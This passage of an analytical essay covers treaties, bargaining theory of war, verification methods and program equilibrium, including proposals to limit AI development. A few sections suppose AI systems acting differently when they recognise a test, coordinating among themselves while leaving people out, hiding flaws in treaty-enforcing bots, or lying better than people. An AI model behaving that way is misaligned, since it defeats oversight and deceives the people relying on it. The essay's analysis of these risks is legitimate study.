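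According to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, Barrett's simplifying assumptions have survived other scholars' attempts to overturn his result. But Osmani and Tol acknowledge that the standard model cannot explain treaties with many members, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Harstad reports that environmental agreements have 25 members on average. A large treaty that required almost nothing of its members would not be surprising, but some large treaties have required a lot.

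Harstad has one explanation for this. Suppose a treaty limits emissions but not investment in clean energy, and its members decide how long it lasts. If a country they expected to join stays out, they sign a short treaty and wait for that country to change its mind. Everyone then invests little, because a country that already has clean energy when the next talks begin will have to accept a tighter limit. The low investment also hurts the country that stayed out, so it has less reason to stay out. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the cost of clean energy rises as steeply as the cost of using less energy, Harstad's formula allows up to 21 members instead of three.

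### Making it costly to stay out

Treaty members could also punish outsiders, for example by restricting trade. In Barrett's model, keeping all 190 countries in the fully cooperative treaty would take a penalty of more than 17,671, which is nearly as much as the 18,050 each member gains from the treaty.

A less ambitious treaty would need a much smaller penalty. If every country had to reduce emissions by 11 units instead of one, a country that left would gain 50, assuming the others kept to their targets. A penalty slightly above 50 would therefore be enough, and the world total would be 2,090. Doubling the extra reduction from 10 units per country to 20 would raise the total to 3,990, but the penalty would have to be four times as large, just over 200.

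William Nordhaus, another economist, proposed a "climate club" along these lines in 2015. Its members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put the same tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. In his simulations of 15 regions, clubs without a tariff achieved very little. A tariff of a few per cent was enough to sustain a large club with a carbon price of 25 dollars a ton. With a carbon price of 100 dollars, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region.

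The club might profit from imposing tariffs, which makes the threat more believable than a threat to pollute. But outsiders can retaliate with tariffs. A club might force a small exporter to join, but a trade war with an economy as large as China or the United States could cost the club's members more than they were willing to pay.

Another device is a minimum participation rule, such as a treaty that takes effect only if all 190 countries join. The rule gives each country a reason to join only if the others would really abandon the treaty when one refuses. If they did, everyone would be back in the situation without a treaty, and the refusing country's own payoff would fall from 18,050 to 189.5. But the other 189 would still get about 17,860 each by going ahead without it, so they would have no reason to abandon the treaty, and the country that refused would know this.

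The threat is more believable if losing one member would make the project not worth doing. Barrett gives an example with 100 countries and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Removing one unit costs 79.5 and is worth 1 to each country. A group of 79 would not run the machines, because each unit would be worth only 79 to the group, but a group of 80 would. If each of the 80 can remove ten units, it pays 795 and gains 800. If one country left, the others would stop, so it would save 795 but lose 800. It therefore stays. The 20 countries outside the treaty gain 800 each without paying. This is unfair to the members, but the treaty still removes 80 per cent of the carbon dioxide that all 100 countries could remove with the machines.

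A catastrophe with a known trigger could have a similar effect. If countries knew exactly how much pollution would cause disaster, each might see that its own restraint could prevent it. Uncertainty about the trigger weakens this incentive, since a country can hope that a little more pollution will be harmless.

Countries that join an agreement may still break their promises. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30 per cent in the following period. But it could negotiate its target for that period or leave before the penalty took effect. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced its withdrawal in 2011.

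Jon Hovi and colleagues would avoid this problem by making countries pay a large deposit into escrow when they join. Countries would get the money back only if they kept their promises. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cheating gains at most 2 per round, so a deposit of slightly more than 2 would make honesty the better choice even if the countries never met again. If inspectors caught only half the violations, the deposit would have to be above 4. Assadi suggests the same method could secure peace treaties.

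The holder of the deposits would have to be beyond the reach of the countries that paid them, yet willing to confiscate a great power's money. Governments could also refuse to sign, so the scheme does more to make members comply than to make countries join. And the stakes may be too high for money to matter. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, and Russia continued its war in Ukraine. Nobody had told Russia in advance that the money was a deposit, so this was not a real test of the idea, but it suggests that a state may give up an enormous sum for something it considers vital.

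### What treaties have achieved

The Montreal Protocol is the best example of worldwide cooperation. Countries signed it in 1987 to stop producing chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. All 198 eligible parties have joined, and they have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it covers. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066.

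The protocol used several of the methods described above. It could take effect only after countries responsible for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals had ratified it, and it restricted trade in them with countries outside the treaty. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and a fund paid for their switch to substitutes.

The Montreal Protocol also addressed an unusually easy problem. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that controls on CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits worth more than $1 trillion, even if no other country acted. The United States therefore had little incentive to leave the work to others. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some of them were well placed to sell the substitutes.

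Even so, someone violated the ban. In 2018, atmospheric chemists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. They later traced around half of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had fallen again. The violation had gone unnoticed for about as long as the five hidden rounds in the earlier example. The agreement survived, partly because most countries no longer needed CFCs.

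The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 deals with a much stronger temptation. It allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to all its other members. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and today nine have it. The treaty probably deserves part of the credit, though American and Soviet protection of their allies also reduced the demand for bombs. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb three years later. In 2025, Israel and the United States decided that Iran was getting too close to a bomb and attacked its nuclear sites without waiting for the treaty's members to agree on a penalty.

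Climate agreements have done worst, as Barrett's model would predict. The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for 35 countries, averaging a 5 per cent cut in emissions from 1990 levels, but the United States never ratified it. Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009) observed that emissions had kept rising after the protocol took effect, and recommended looking back to Montreal for a better model. The Paris Agreement of 2015 attracted nearly every country by letting each choose its own target, with no penalty for missing it. The United States left for the second time in January 2026. World greenhouse gas emissions reached 57.7 billion tons in 2024, according to the UN Environment Programme, about 50 per cent more than in 1990, though they might have risen faster without the agreements.

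Attempts to limit AI development are at a much earlier stage. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes an agreement under which states would ban the training of AI systems above a set amount of computing power, move most AI chips into monitored data centres and inspect one another. He argues that governments could lose the ability to do this if chips spread to untracked locations, or if developers learn to train dangerous systems on many small clusters. Better methods also reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of 3 to 60 a year on the estimates he cites. At the lowest rate, the limit would have to fall by a factor of 243 in five years to stay equally strict. Once a dangerous system exists, its owner can copy it, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. Barnett recommends acting early because nobody can tell in advance when it will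 be too late. He cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites, as a partial precedent. Dasdan (2025), in the preliminary working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, is more pessimistic, arguing that limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence" after a summit between their presidents. The American side also announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents, but such talks are still far from limits that either country could enforce.

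### Holding out against selection

Neither a world government nor an agreement meant to prevent an evolutionary future could punish a member that had secretly grown strong enough to defy it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of retaliation deters cheating only if the cheater ends up worse off than if it had cooperated. If cheating made a country so strong that it came out ahead even after retaliation, a perfectly patient government would still have a reason to cheat.

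The other members might not have long to notice. Suppose a country with 1 per cent of the world's military strength doubles its forces every year while all other countries' forces stay the same. It would be stronger than all the others combined in less than seven years. If the others discovered this after three years, they could stop it easily, because they would be more than 12 times as strong. After six years they would be only about one and a half times as strong. A delay as long as the one in detecting the CFC-11 emissions would use up most of the time available.

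The agreement would also need more complete coverage than the Non-Proliferation Treaty has. Nine nuclear powers are less dangerous than 25, so a treaty that most countries obey is valuable even if a few do not. But if one country outside an agreement can keep outgrowing those inside it, the members have only delayed the outcome they wanted to prevent, unless they are willing to stop that country by force.

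This is likely to get harder over time. The Montreal Protocol became easier to keep as the substitutes for CFCs improved, until hardly anyone wanted to break it. But a practice that drives selection stays tempting as long as it gives an advantage, which may be greatest when everybody else abstains. Any government in the agreement could also be replaced by one with different aims. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is less than 60 years old, and a member can leave with three months' notice.

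The rules would also have to keep up with new practices. Under the Montreal Protocol, two thirds of the members can vote to phase out a listed chemical faster, and the decision binds even those who voted against it. But adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An agreement to prevent an evolutionary future would probably need binding majority decisions on new practices too, along with its own inspectors and a joint force to act on what they found. It would then look much like a confederation and share some of the dangers of a world government.

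An agreement is more likely to hold if only a few actors can do what it forbids. Barrett's limit of three members is a serious problem when 190 countries all matter equally, but not when only two or three powers could build the technology. Those powers could watch each other closely, and each would know that leaving would end the agreement. They would also have to stop everyone else from acquiring the technology, as the nuclear powers have tried to do, so the agreement might last only as long as the technology remained difficult to build.

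## Why rational parties fail to agree, and what technology could change

Even two or three powers that would all gain from an agreement may fail to reach one. War is the clearest example, because the two sides could have divided what was in dispute before fighting and avoided the deaths and expense. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked what stops rational leaders from making such a deal. His answer also applies to agreements that restrain competition, since these also require each party to give up something it might win by force or by racing ahead.

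### The range of deals that beat fighting

Suppose countries A and B both claim a territory, and the whole of it is worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins it all with probability p, and the war costs A an amount a and B an amount b. On average, A gets p − a from fighting and B gets 1 − p − b. Both therefore do better with any peaceful division that gives A a share x where

p − a < x < p + b

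Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, A's chance of winning a war, p, is 0.6, and war would do 0.1 of damage to each side. A then expects 0.5 from fighting and B expects 0.3, so both do better with any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, the combined damage to the two sides, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

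The result assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling with their country's survival. Fearon thinks this is true of nearly all leaders, with Hitler as a possible exception. He leaves out cases where leaders get the benefits of a war while their citizens suffer the harm, although he considers these cases very important in practice.

The thing in dispute also has to be divisible. The Spanish throne, the immediate dispute before the Franco-Prussian War, could go to only one prince. But the side that gave it up could have taken money or land instead, or the two sides could have drawn lots, as Mafia families have apparently done with construction contracts. Fearon suspects that when leaders refuse such compromises, domestic politics is usually the obstacle. That leaves private information and commitment problems as his two main reasons why rational states fail to reach a deal within the bargaining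 range.

### What each side cannot show the other

Private information is what one party knows about its own strength or resolve and cannot, or will not, credibly show the other. It can make both sides too optimistic. Suppose A puts its chance of winning a war over a territory at 0.8, and B puts its own chance at 0.6. If each side expects losses from fighting worth 0.1 of the territory, A will insist on at least 0.7 of it and B on at least 0.5. These demands add up to 1.2, which is more than the whole territory. In general, no deal is possible when the two estimates add up to more than 1 + a + b, where a and b are the losses A and B expect from fighting.

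Two rational countries with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so they could avoid this by sharing what they know. But each also wants a good deal. Suppose both agree that p is 0.6, but A doesn't know how much B would suffer in a war. A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B's cost is 0.3 and a 40 per cent chance that it is 0.1. If A demands just under 0.7, B will accept in either case. If A demands just under 0.9, B will accept only if its cost is high. Otherwise they will fight a war, which is worth 0.5 to A. The larger demand brings A almost 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 on average, so A will make it and run a 40 per cent risk of war. B could announce that its cost is low, but it would say so even if its cost were high, so A would learn nothing.

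German leaders reasoned this way in 1914. On 18 July their secretary of state predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister warned that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the warning had little effect. To be believed, a country has to do something a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as mobilizing its army, and mobilization can bring on the war it was meant to prevent.

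Military strength is even harder to reveal than resolve, because revealing a military advantage can reduce it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff expected an even chance of winning if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. It might have won concessions by telling Russia how it planned to fight, but doing so would have ruined the plan.

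A hidden second-strike force creates the same difficulty today. These are nuclear weapons that can survive a surprise attack and retaliate, often because submarines carry them. They deter an attacker who believes they would survive, but the most convincing proof would be to show where the submarines are, and the attacker could then sink them. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi says the United States could win Russia's trust by letting it put microphones in the Pentagon, but this would leave the United States much weaker.

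Fearon doubts that secrets explain most disagreements about strength. If they did, leaders who met a stubborn opponent would often conclude that it must be stronger than they had thought, and he knew of no clear case of this. Leaders may instead have reasoned badly about a complicated subject. If so, better proof of each side's strength would help less than better judgement. Assadi thinks AI assistants might improve leaders' judgement somewhat, for example by helping them see that they are about to start a total war when they expect a limited one. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that trustworthy AI could correct rivals who overestimate themselves out of national pride. But they add that verifying an AI system's honesty would be hard, and convincing the public of it would be harder still.

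### Proving strength without giving it away

A country that wants to show its strength safely needs a way to prove one fact without revealing anything else. Cryptographers call such a method a zero-knowledge proof. The standard illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, which a colour-blind woman can't tell apart. She shows them to a man who sees colours, puts them behind her back, and either swaps them or leaves them as they are. Then she shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. He can always answer correctly, whereas someone who was guessing would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, she can be almost certain that the balls differ, but she still doesn't know which one is red.

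Physicists have adapted the idea to nuclear disarmament. Suppose an inspector wants to check that a warhead awaiting dismantlement matches a genuine one, without learning how either is built. A machine fires neutrons through each warhead, and detectors on the far side count how many get through. The raw counts would reveal the design, so the owner secretly loads each detector beforehand with enough counts to bring its total for a genuine warhead to the same number, say 1,000. If the warheads match, every detector shows about 1,000, which doesn't reveal the design. An owner could load one set of detectors to suit a fake, but the inspector randomly chooses which set goes with which warhead, so this trick fails half the time in each round. A team at Princeton demonstrated a version of the method in 2016, using metal blocks in place of warheads.

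Such a test cannot detect warheads that the owner never presents, and someone has to establish that the reference warhead is genuine. It would also not show whether a submarine force could survive an attack, because that depends on the attacker's secrets too. To find that out, the two countries would need privacy-preserving computation, which lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing each other the data. One country could enter the positions of its submarines and the other could enter data on its ability to find them, and both would see only how many submarines would probably survive.

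The result would be only as accurate as the data, and both countries would have reason to exaggerate. They would need sensors that each trusted to record the other's forces correctly, and building those would be harder than doing the calculation. The result could also be dangerous, because if it showed that no submarines would survive, the attacker would learn that now was the time to strike. A country that feared this result would refuse to take part, and its refusal would make it look weak.

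Neutral people might serve some of the same purpose. Assadi points out that countries at war usually let the Red Cross operate on their territory because they believe it won't spy on them, and he imagines a college of weapons inspectors with a similar reputation. Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector that would have full access to a computer system, report whether it had found a crime, and then delete everything else from its memory. Anyone could read its source code, but the country under inspection would still have to check that the machine was running the published program and that the hardware kept no copy of the data it inspected.

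Resolve is a state of mind, so proving it would take reliable lie detection. Present techniques are apparently not very reliable, and even a good one would leave doubt. Suppose half of all leaders who threaten war are bluffing, and a detector correctly classifies 90 per cent of both bluffers and honest leaders. A leader who passes the test still has a one in ten chance of being a bluffer. The test can also detect only what the leader believes, so a government could send a negotiator it had deliberately misled, or replace a sincere leader the following month. An artificial agent might be easier to examine than a human one, but the other side would need to know that the agent it examined would make the decisions in a crisis, and that nobody had altered it since.

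Verification proposals for AI, such as the monitored data centres in Barnett's plan, are much less ambitious than any of this.

### Promises that the stronger side would break

Two countries that know everything about each other may still fight if the stronger one can't commit to keeping a bargain. Assadi gives the example of two countries that agree the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. The obvious compromise is to give it 60 per cent of the disputed resources. But those resources might include mines and high ground that would raise its chance of winning a later war to 75 per cent. If war would lose each country the equivalent of 10 per cent of the resources, the first would then accept no less than 65 per cent and could get as much as 85. The second could end up with only 15 per cent, whereas by fighting at once it can expect 30. It therefore refuses a compromise that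 both would have preferred to war if it could have lasted.

Finland may have been in this position in 1939, when Stalin demanded some small islands, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused because they feared he would use the islands to press for more, and their refusal led to war. Assadi hears the same argument when someone proposes that Ukraine recognize Russian control of Crimea in return for peace, and others reply that Russia could invade again in ten years. Fearon adds that this kind of commitment problem causes war only under restrictive conditions. If the sides can hand over land in small enough pieces, they can adjust the bargain as their strength changes. The danger arises when even the smallest possible transfer makes one side much stronger.

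A shift in power can also prevent a deal when neither side hands anything over. Suppose a territory yields 1 unit a year, and each year's yield is worth 0.9 times the previous year's, so the territory is worth 10 in total. War costs each side 1. B has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war this year, but A is growing, and from next year B's chance will be only 30 per cent. If B fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If it waits until next year, it could expect only 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 from fighting, so A will offer it no more than the equivalent, 0.2 a year. Even if A gives B all of this year's yield, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to B, so B attacks.

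Both countries would have preferred to split the territory equally forever, which would have been worth 5 to each. A would gladly promise this to avoid being attacked, but B knows that A will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger. Fearon stresses that B fights to avoid the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect A to attack. German leaders similarly feared Russia's growing army in 1914, though Fearon thinks this fear made them more willing to risk war but didn't cause the war by itself.

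A country close to a decisive lead in AI would face an extreme form of this problem. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both of Fearon's mechanisms, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

Weapons that favour a surprise attack can have the same effect even if power is stable. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first but only 0.45 if B does. A will refrain from attacking only if it receives at least 0.65 of the territory, and B only if it receives at least 0.45, so no division can satisfy both. Repeated dealings help many agreements hold, but they don't help here because a country destroyed by a surprise attack cannot retaliate in the next round.

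A rising country can sometimes solve the problem by giving away part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. A rising country that doesn't give up some of its strength needs another way to limit what it can do later.

### Machines that would enforce a deal

Assadi's closest precedent for a peace treaty secured by escrow is the joint body that the United States and Iran set up after the Iranian Revolution to settle claims between them. He says it worked through more than 90 per cent of the claims and made payments from a pool of frozen Iranian assets. But the money was already in American banks, so nobody had to persuade Iran to hand it over.

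Cryptographic escrow would replace the bank with a program that runs on many independent computers, holds the deposit, and releases it under conditions fixed in advance. Existing services of this kind mostly handle ransomware payments and other deals that legitimate institutions refuse. To secure a peace treaty, the program would also need a way to detect violations. Assadi imagines a system that scans the news for signs of an invasion. With billions of dollars at stake, a country would have good reason to plant false reports or attack the system.

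Bostrom and Shulman consider a stronger device, a "treaty bot", which is an AI system designed to enforce a treaty. It could handle agreements that depend on judgement, such as a promise not to threaten a neighbour, where a simple program could not identify a threat. For many of these tasks it would have to be at least as capable as a person.

Rivals who don't trust each other could build the bot together and make it transparent to both. This fails if one of them is skilled enough to hide a flaw that the other cannot find, and a programming contest has already shown that jointly inspected verification software can hide cheating. Alternatively, the less skilled party could design the bot and the more skilled one could inspect it, since the less skilled party is unlikely to hide anything its rival would miss. But the less skilled party may be unable to build a good enough bot. Formal verification,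 which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, could make flaws harder to hide, although the parties might still misunderstand what the specification allows.

A treaty bot also needs some way to make a great power obey. If it commands forces that can defeat any of its makers, it is close to being a world government, and it may also be impossible to correct. If each country instead installs the bot in its own army to prevent its weapons from being used to attack, every country has to be sure that the others have no weapons outside the bot's control.

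### Programs that read each other's code

Commitment may be easier when the parties are themselves programs. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced "program equilibrium" in 2004. Each player submits a program to act for it, and each program can read the other's source code before moving. According to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), a pair of programs is in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

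Suppose two players play a single round of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual cheating pays 1 each, and a lone cheat gets 5 while the victim gets 0. Each submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. A player who switched to any other program would be cheated and get at most 1, so neither wants to switch. This makes cooperation stable in a single round, which ordinary players can achieve only by meeting repeatedly.

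This program is fragile, because an extra space in the other's code makes it cheat. A better program would cooperate if it could prove that the other would cooperate with it. Although each program's choice then depends on the other's, two such programs will both cooperate if they have enough time to search for a proof. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the statement "both programs cooperate". If S were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make S true. The system can prove this, so by the theorem it can also prove S.

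Searching for proofs about a complicated program is rarely practical. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) instead uses language models to interpret programs approximately, so that each player responds to what the other's code appears to mean. This works on a wider range of programs, but a model can misinterpret code, and a rival could write code to exploit such mistakes.

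*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) has language models write the programs. The two players exchange code before play, and each program receives the other's source code as an input. In the two-player games, the models wrote programs that analysed their opponent's code and adapted their strategy to it. This shows that current models can use the kind of transparency that Tennenholtz described. It is weaker evidence that they could make binding promises about themselves, because the programs are explicit and readable, unlike the models that write them.

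### Whether advanced AIs would coordinate almost perfectly

Some writers expect advanced AI systems to solve coordination problems easily. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, argued in 2022 that sufficiently intelligent agents could probably behave as a single agent even if people tried to play them against each other. Assadi explains the usual reasoning, which is that an AI system could rewrite itself so that it would keep a promise, such as to reward those who help it, and then show its code to prove that it had done so.

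The view is also linked to functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares. Under this theory, an agent should choose as if it were deciding the output of its reasoning wherever that same reasoning occurs. Two agents that reason alike would then both cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, since neither can expect to cheat while the other cooperates. Assadi points out that the argument from readable code doesn't depend on this theory.

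He objects that reading an AI's code may not reveal what it would do. If future systems are much larger versions of today's neural networks, their behaviour will come from billions of numbers that nobody wrote or fully understands. The systems may find these numbers as hard to read or deliberately change as people find their own brains. Two AIs could exchange all their numbers and still not know what the other would do in a situation new to both. They could test copies of each other in simulated crises, but a copy that recognized the test might behave better than the original would in a real crisis.

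Assadi grants that AI systems might redesign themselves to be more readable, even if this made them somewhat less efficient, because others would then be more willing to deal with them. He also thinks AIs are more likely than humans to become able to make verifiable commitments, because we know that human minds are hard to read but don't yet know what future AIs will be like. Bostrom and Shulman note that copying might help too, because copies of an AI whose goals don't refer to itself would all want the same thing. But this wouldn't reconcile them with a rival group that had different goals.

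Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, doubt that greater intelligence alone would be enough. Developers mostly train and test AI systems on data and benchmarks that don't react to them, but once in use, the systems meet people and other AIs that adapt to them. In one hypothetical example, rival reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, and restaurants respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, even though each system does its job. A game can have several stable outcomes, and intelligent players may settle into a bad one. This is a position paper about current training methods, so it doesn't show that AIs that could read and rewrite themselves would fail in the same way. But readable code wouldn't guarantee a good outcome either. It is also stable for both players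 to use programs that always cheat, because neither gains by changing its program alone.

If Yudkowsky is right that AIs would coordinate well with one another, competition among them is unlikely to produce an evolutionary future. This might not benefit humanity, since the AIs could leave people out of their agreements.

### Whether technology favours openness or deception

Better technology could also help liars. Bostrom and Shulman expect that AI systems whose workings are hidden could be better at lying than people are, and that wider use of cryptography could make some activities harder to detect. Assadi thinks it is far too early to be confident which side will gain more. Honest parties have one advantage because they can choose to accept the burdens of transparency when they want others to believe them, but a deceiver needs only one flaw that the inspectors miss.

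The balance probably depends on what a party has to prove. To show that a particular warhead is genuine, or that a particular program will cooperate, its owner can present that one object for examination. An agreement to prevent an evolutionary future would require proof that something does not exist anywhere, such as a secret computing centre full of altered minds. Zero-knowledge proofs and readable code don't help find a centre that nobody has declared, so inspectors would need access to every place where it could be.

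Better commitment has a different drawback, because it makes threats as believable as promises. In the first example, both sides prefer any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the territory to war. Suppose they would normally settle on 0.6, but A installs a device that will start a war unless it gets 0.69. B does best to give in, since it then keeps 0.31 and can expect only 0.3 from war. But if B has meanwhile installed a device that will start a war unless A accepts 0.51, neither side can back down. The war leaves A with 0.5 and B with 0.3 on average, and both would have done better with any deal in the range.

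Program equilibrium has the same weakness. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player could submit a program that cooperates half the time if the other player always cooperates, and otherwise always cheats. The other player gets 1.5 on average by always cooperating and 1 by refusing, while the first player gets 4 on average if the other accepts. Readable code makes both this bargain and the fair one enforceable, but it doesn't determine which one the players will reach.

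A country could protect itself by committing first to refuse any demand above 0.6, provided its rivals could see the commitment before they made their own. Bostrom and Shulman hope that AI could discourage such aggressive bargaining, but they think it will help more with enforcing agreements than with reaching them. They also warn that stronger coordination among a few actors can weaken coordination at a higher level, as when firms form a cartel that resists regulation. States or firms that profited from a practice the rest of the world wanted to ban could also use treaty bots to ensure that none of them gave it up.

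## Whether wealth and shared values would make agreement easier

Parties who want the same outcome need treaties much less. Assadi gives the example of a socialist and a conservative who each hand out their own side's pamphlets to educate the public. Suppose each has $1,000, typesetting a pamphlet costs $500, and each copy costs $1. Working separately, they print 500 copies each. Two socialists could share the typesetting and print 1,500 between them. The socialist and the conservative can't do this unless one of them pays for pamphlets he thinks are harmful.

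Strictly speaking, a collective action problem exists only when what benefits the person acting differs from what benefits the group. Two socialists who care only about how many socialist pamphlets reach the public don't have this problem, because each gains equally from every copy, whoever pays for it. Most socialists also care about their own money, though, and would rather the other one paid. The goal also has to be shared and not merely similar, since two people who each want to be king can't both succeed. Even a group with a shared goal can lack information or organize its work badly, and Assadi accepts that such failures might in principle be serious enough to leave the future uncoordinated.

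Two changes might make people's preferences clash less in future. People may become so rich that fighting over resources is no longer worthwhile, and their moral and political views may converge.

### Why rich parties might prefer a deal

An extra thousand dollars usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists often model this with logarithmic utility, in which doubling someone's wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction whatever they started with.

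Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, considers a huge expansion of the world's resources, which he expects advanced AI to make possible. Suppose two parties each hold half of everything. If the total grows by 50 per cent and one party takes 90 per cent of it, the other is left with less than a third of what it had before. If the total grows a thousandfold, the same split leaves the other party with 200 times what it had. Drexler argues that greed would then gain a party little and could start a conflict in which it would lose far more.

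With logarithmic utility, a party that takes 90 per cent of resources instead of half gains the same satisfaction however much resources have grown, because its holdings are always multiplied by 1.8. But the more resources grow, the more the party has to lose. Suppose a grab for 90 per cent might start a conflict that leaves both parties with only what they had at the beginning. If resources grow by 50 per cent, the grab is worth trying unless the risk of conflict is above 59 per cent. If they grow a thousandfold, a risk of 8 per cent is enough to deter it.

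Drexler (2024) points out in a later written version, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, that the argument treats the whole expansion as a single decision. If the same growth came as ten doublings, and the parties divided each one separately, trying to grab the first doubling would be worth any risk up to 46 per cent. The parties therefore have to anticipate the abundance, but in 2018 Drexler thought serious policy discussion had no room for the idea. He also concedes that some people value power over others, which stays just as scarce as wealth grows, and that conflicts can outlast the competition for resources that caused them.

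Prosperity also makes victory more valuable, because there is more to seize, but an attacker who is already rich benefits less from seizing it. Assadi quotes Ben Garfinkel, who supervised his research, on these two opposing effects. Which is stronger depends on how quickly people become satisfied as their wealth grows, and Garfinkel argues from empirical evidence that this happens quickly enough for conflict to lose its appeal.

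A simplified example includes both effects. Two equal parties each hold wealth W. If they fight, the winner takes everything and has 2W, while the loser falls to s, a bare subsistence. With logarithmic utility, a party whose chance of winning is p does better by fighting than by keeping what it has if

p ln(2W) + (1 − p) ln(s) > ln(W)

which rearranges to

p > ln(W/s) / ln(2W/s)

If each party has twice the subsistence level of wealth, fighting is worthwhile for a party whose odds of winning are better than even. At ten times subsistence, a party needs a 77 per cent chance of winning for fighting to be worthwhile, and at a hundred times it needs 87 per cent. If two parties that rich agree about the odds, both will prefer peace unless one is very likely to win.

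Wealth also widens the range of deals they would accept. With even odds, a party at twice subsistence would fight unless it got at least half of their combined wealth. At ten times subsistence it would settle for 22 per cent, and at a hundred times for 7 per cent. This makes it easier to find a deal that both sides prefer to war, but it also lets an opponent who doesn't mind fighting demand nearly everything.

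In this model, wealth discourages war only because a defeated party falls to the same level however rich it was before, so richer parties lose a larger share of their wealth. If the loser always kept half of its wealth, fighting would be worthwhile at anything better than even odds for rich and poor alike.

Research on civil wars gives some idea of how the two effects compare. *Civil War*, Blattman and Miguel's review of the economic literature, reports a robust link between civil war and both low income per head and slow growth. But wars also make countries poor, so the link alone doesn't show that poverty causes them. *Growth, Democracy, and Civil War*, by Bruckner and Ciccone, uses changes in international commodity prices, which affect growth in sub-Saharan Africa, to separate cause from effect. It finds that lower growth makes civil war more likely in countries without democratic institutions,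 but finds no link in democracies.

Besley and Persson's *The Incidence of Civil War* finds that a country has more civil war when world prices for its exports are higher, as one would expect if larger spoils attract fighters. It finds the same for higher import prices, which make a country poorer. Both of Garfinkel's effects therefore seem real. None of these studies can show which would be stronger among nuclear powers a thousand times richer than today's.

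### Actors who never have enough

Assadi warns that logarithmic utility is a fact about present-day human psychology and might not last. If the parties in the example valued resources linearly, so that twice as much was always twice as good, fighting would pay when

p > (W − s) / (2W − s)

This comes to 33 per cent at twice subsistence, 47 per cent at ten times and just under 50 per cent at a hundred times. The figure would never rise above 50 per cent, however rich the parties became, so the stronger one would always have a reason to fight unless the war would destroy enough to deter it.

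Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives examples of people who might want more resources however rich they became. One might want 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as much as 1,000. Another might collect galaxies for their own sake or want ever more shrines to her own image. Others might care about having more than their rivals, so no amount of growth could satisfy everyone.

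Wealth could even bring out such preferences in people who now seem easy to satisfy. Imagine a ruler who gets logarithmic utility from her own consumption and a millionth of a unit of utility from each dollar she spends on monuments to herself. She would spend her first million dollars on consumption and every dollar after that on monuments. Suppose that winning a war against an equal rival would double her wealth, and losing would leave her with one dollar. She would need a 93 per cent chance of winning to go to war if she had a million dollars, but only slightly more than 50 per cent if she had a billion.

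The same could happen with generous aims. Somebody who wants as many happy people as possible may never have enough resources, and could clash with somebody who wants to fill the same galaxies with something else. Forethought also doubts that wealth will make most people generous. It estimates that the world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of the roughly $800 billion that their $16 trillion or so of wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return.

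### Whether people would come to want the same things

Many political disagreements may be about facts rather than values. A socialist and a conservative might both want less poverty and disagree only about which policies reduce it. Assadi suggests that better social science could help them agree, and AI might provide it sooner.

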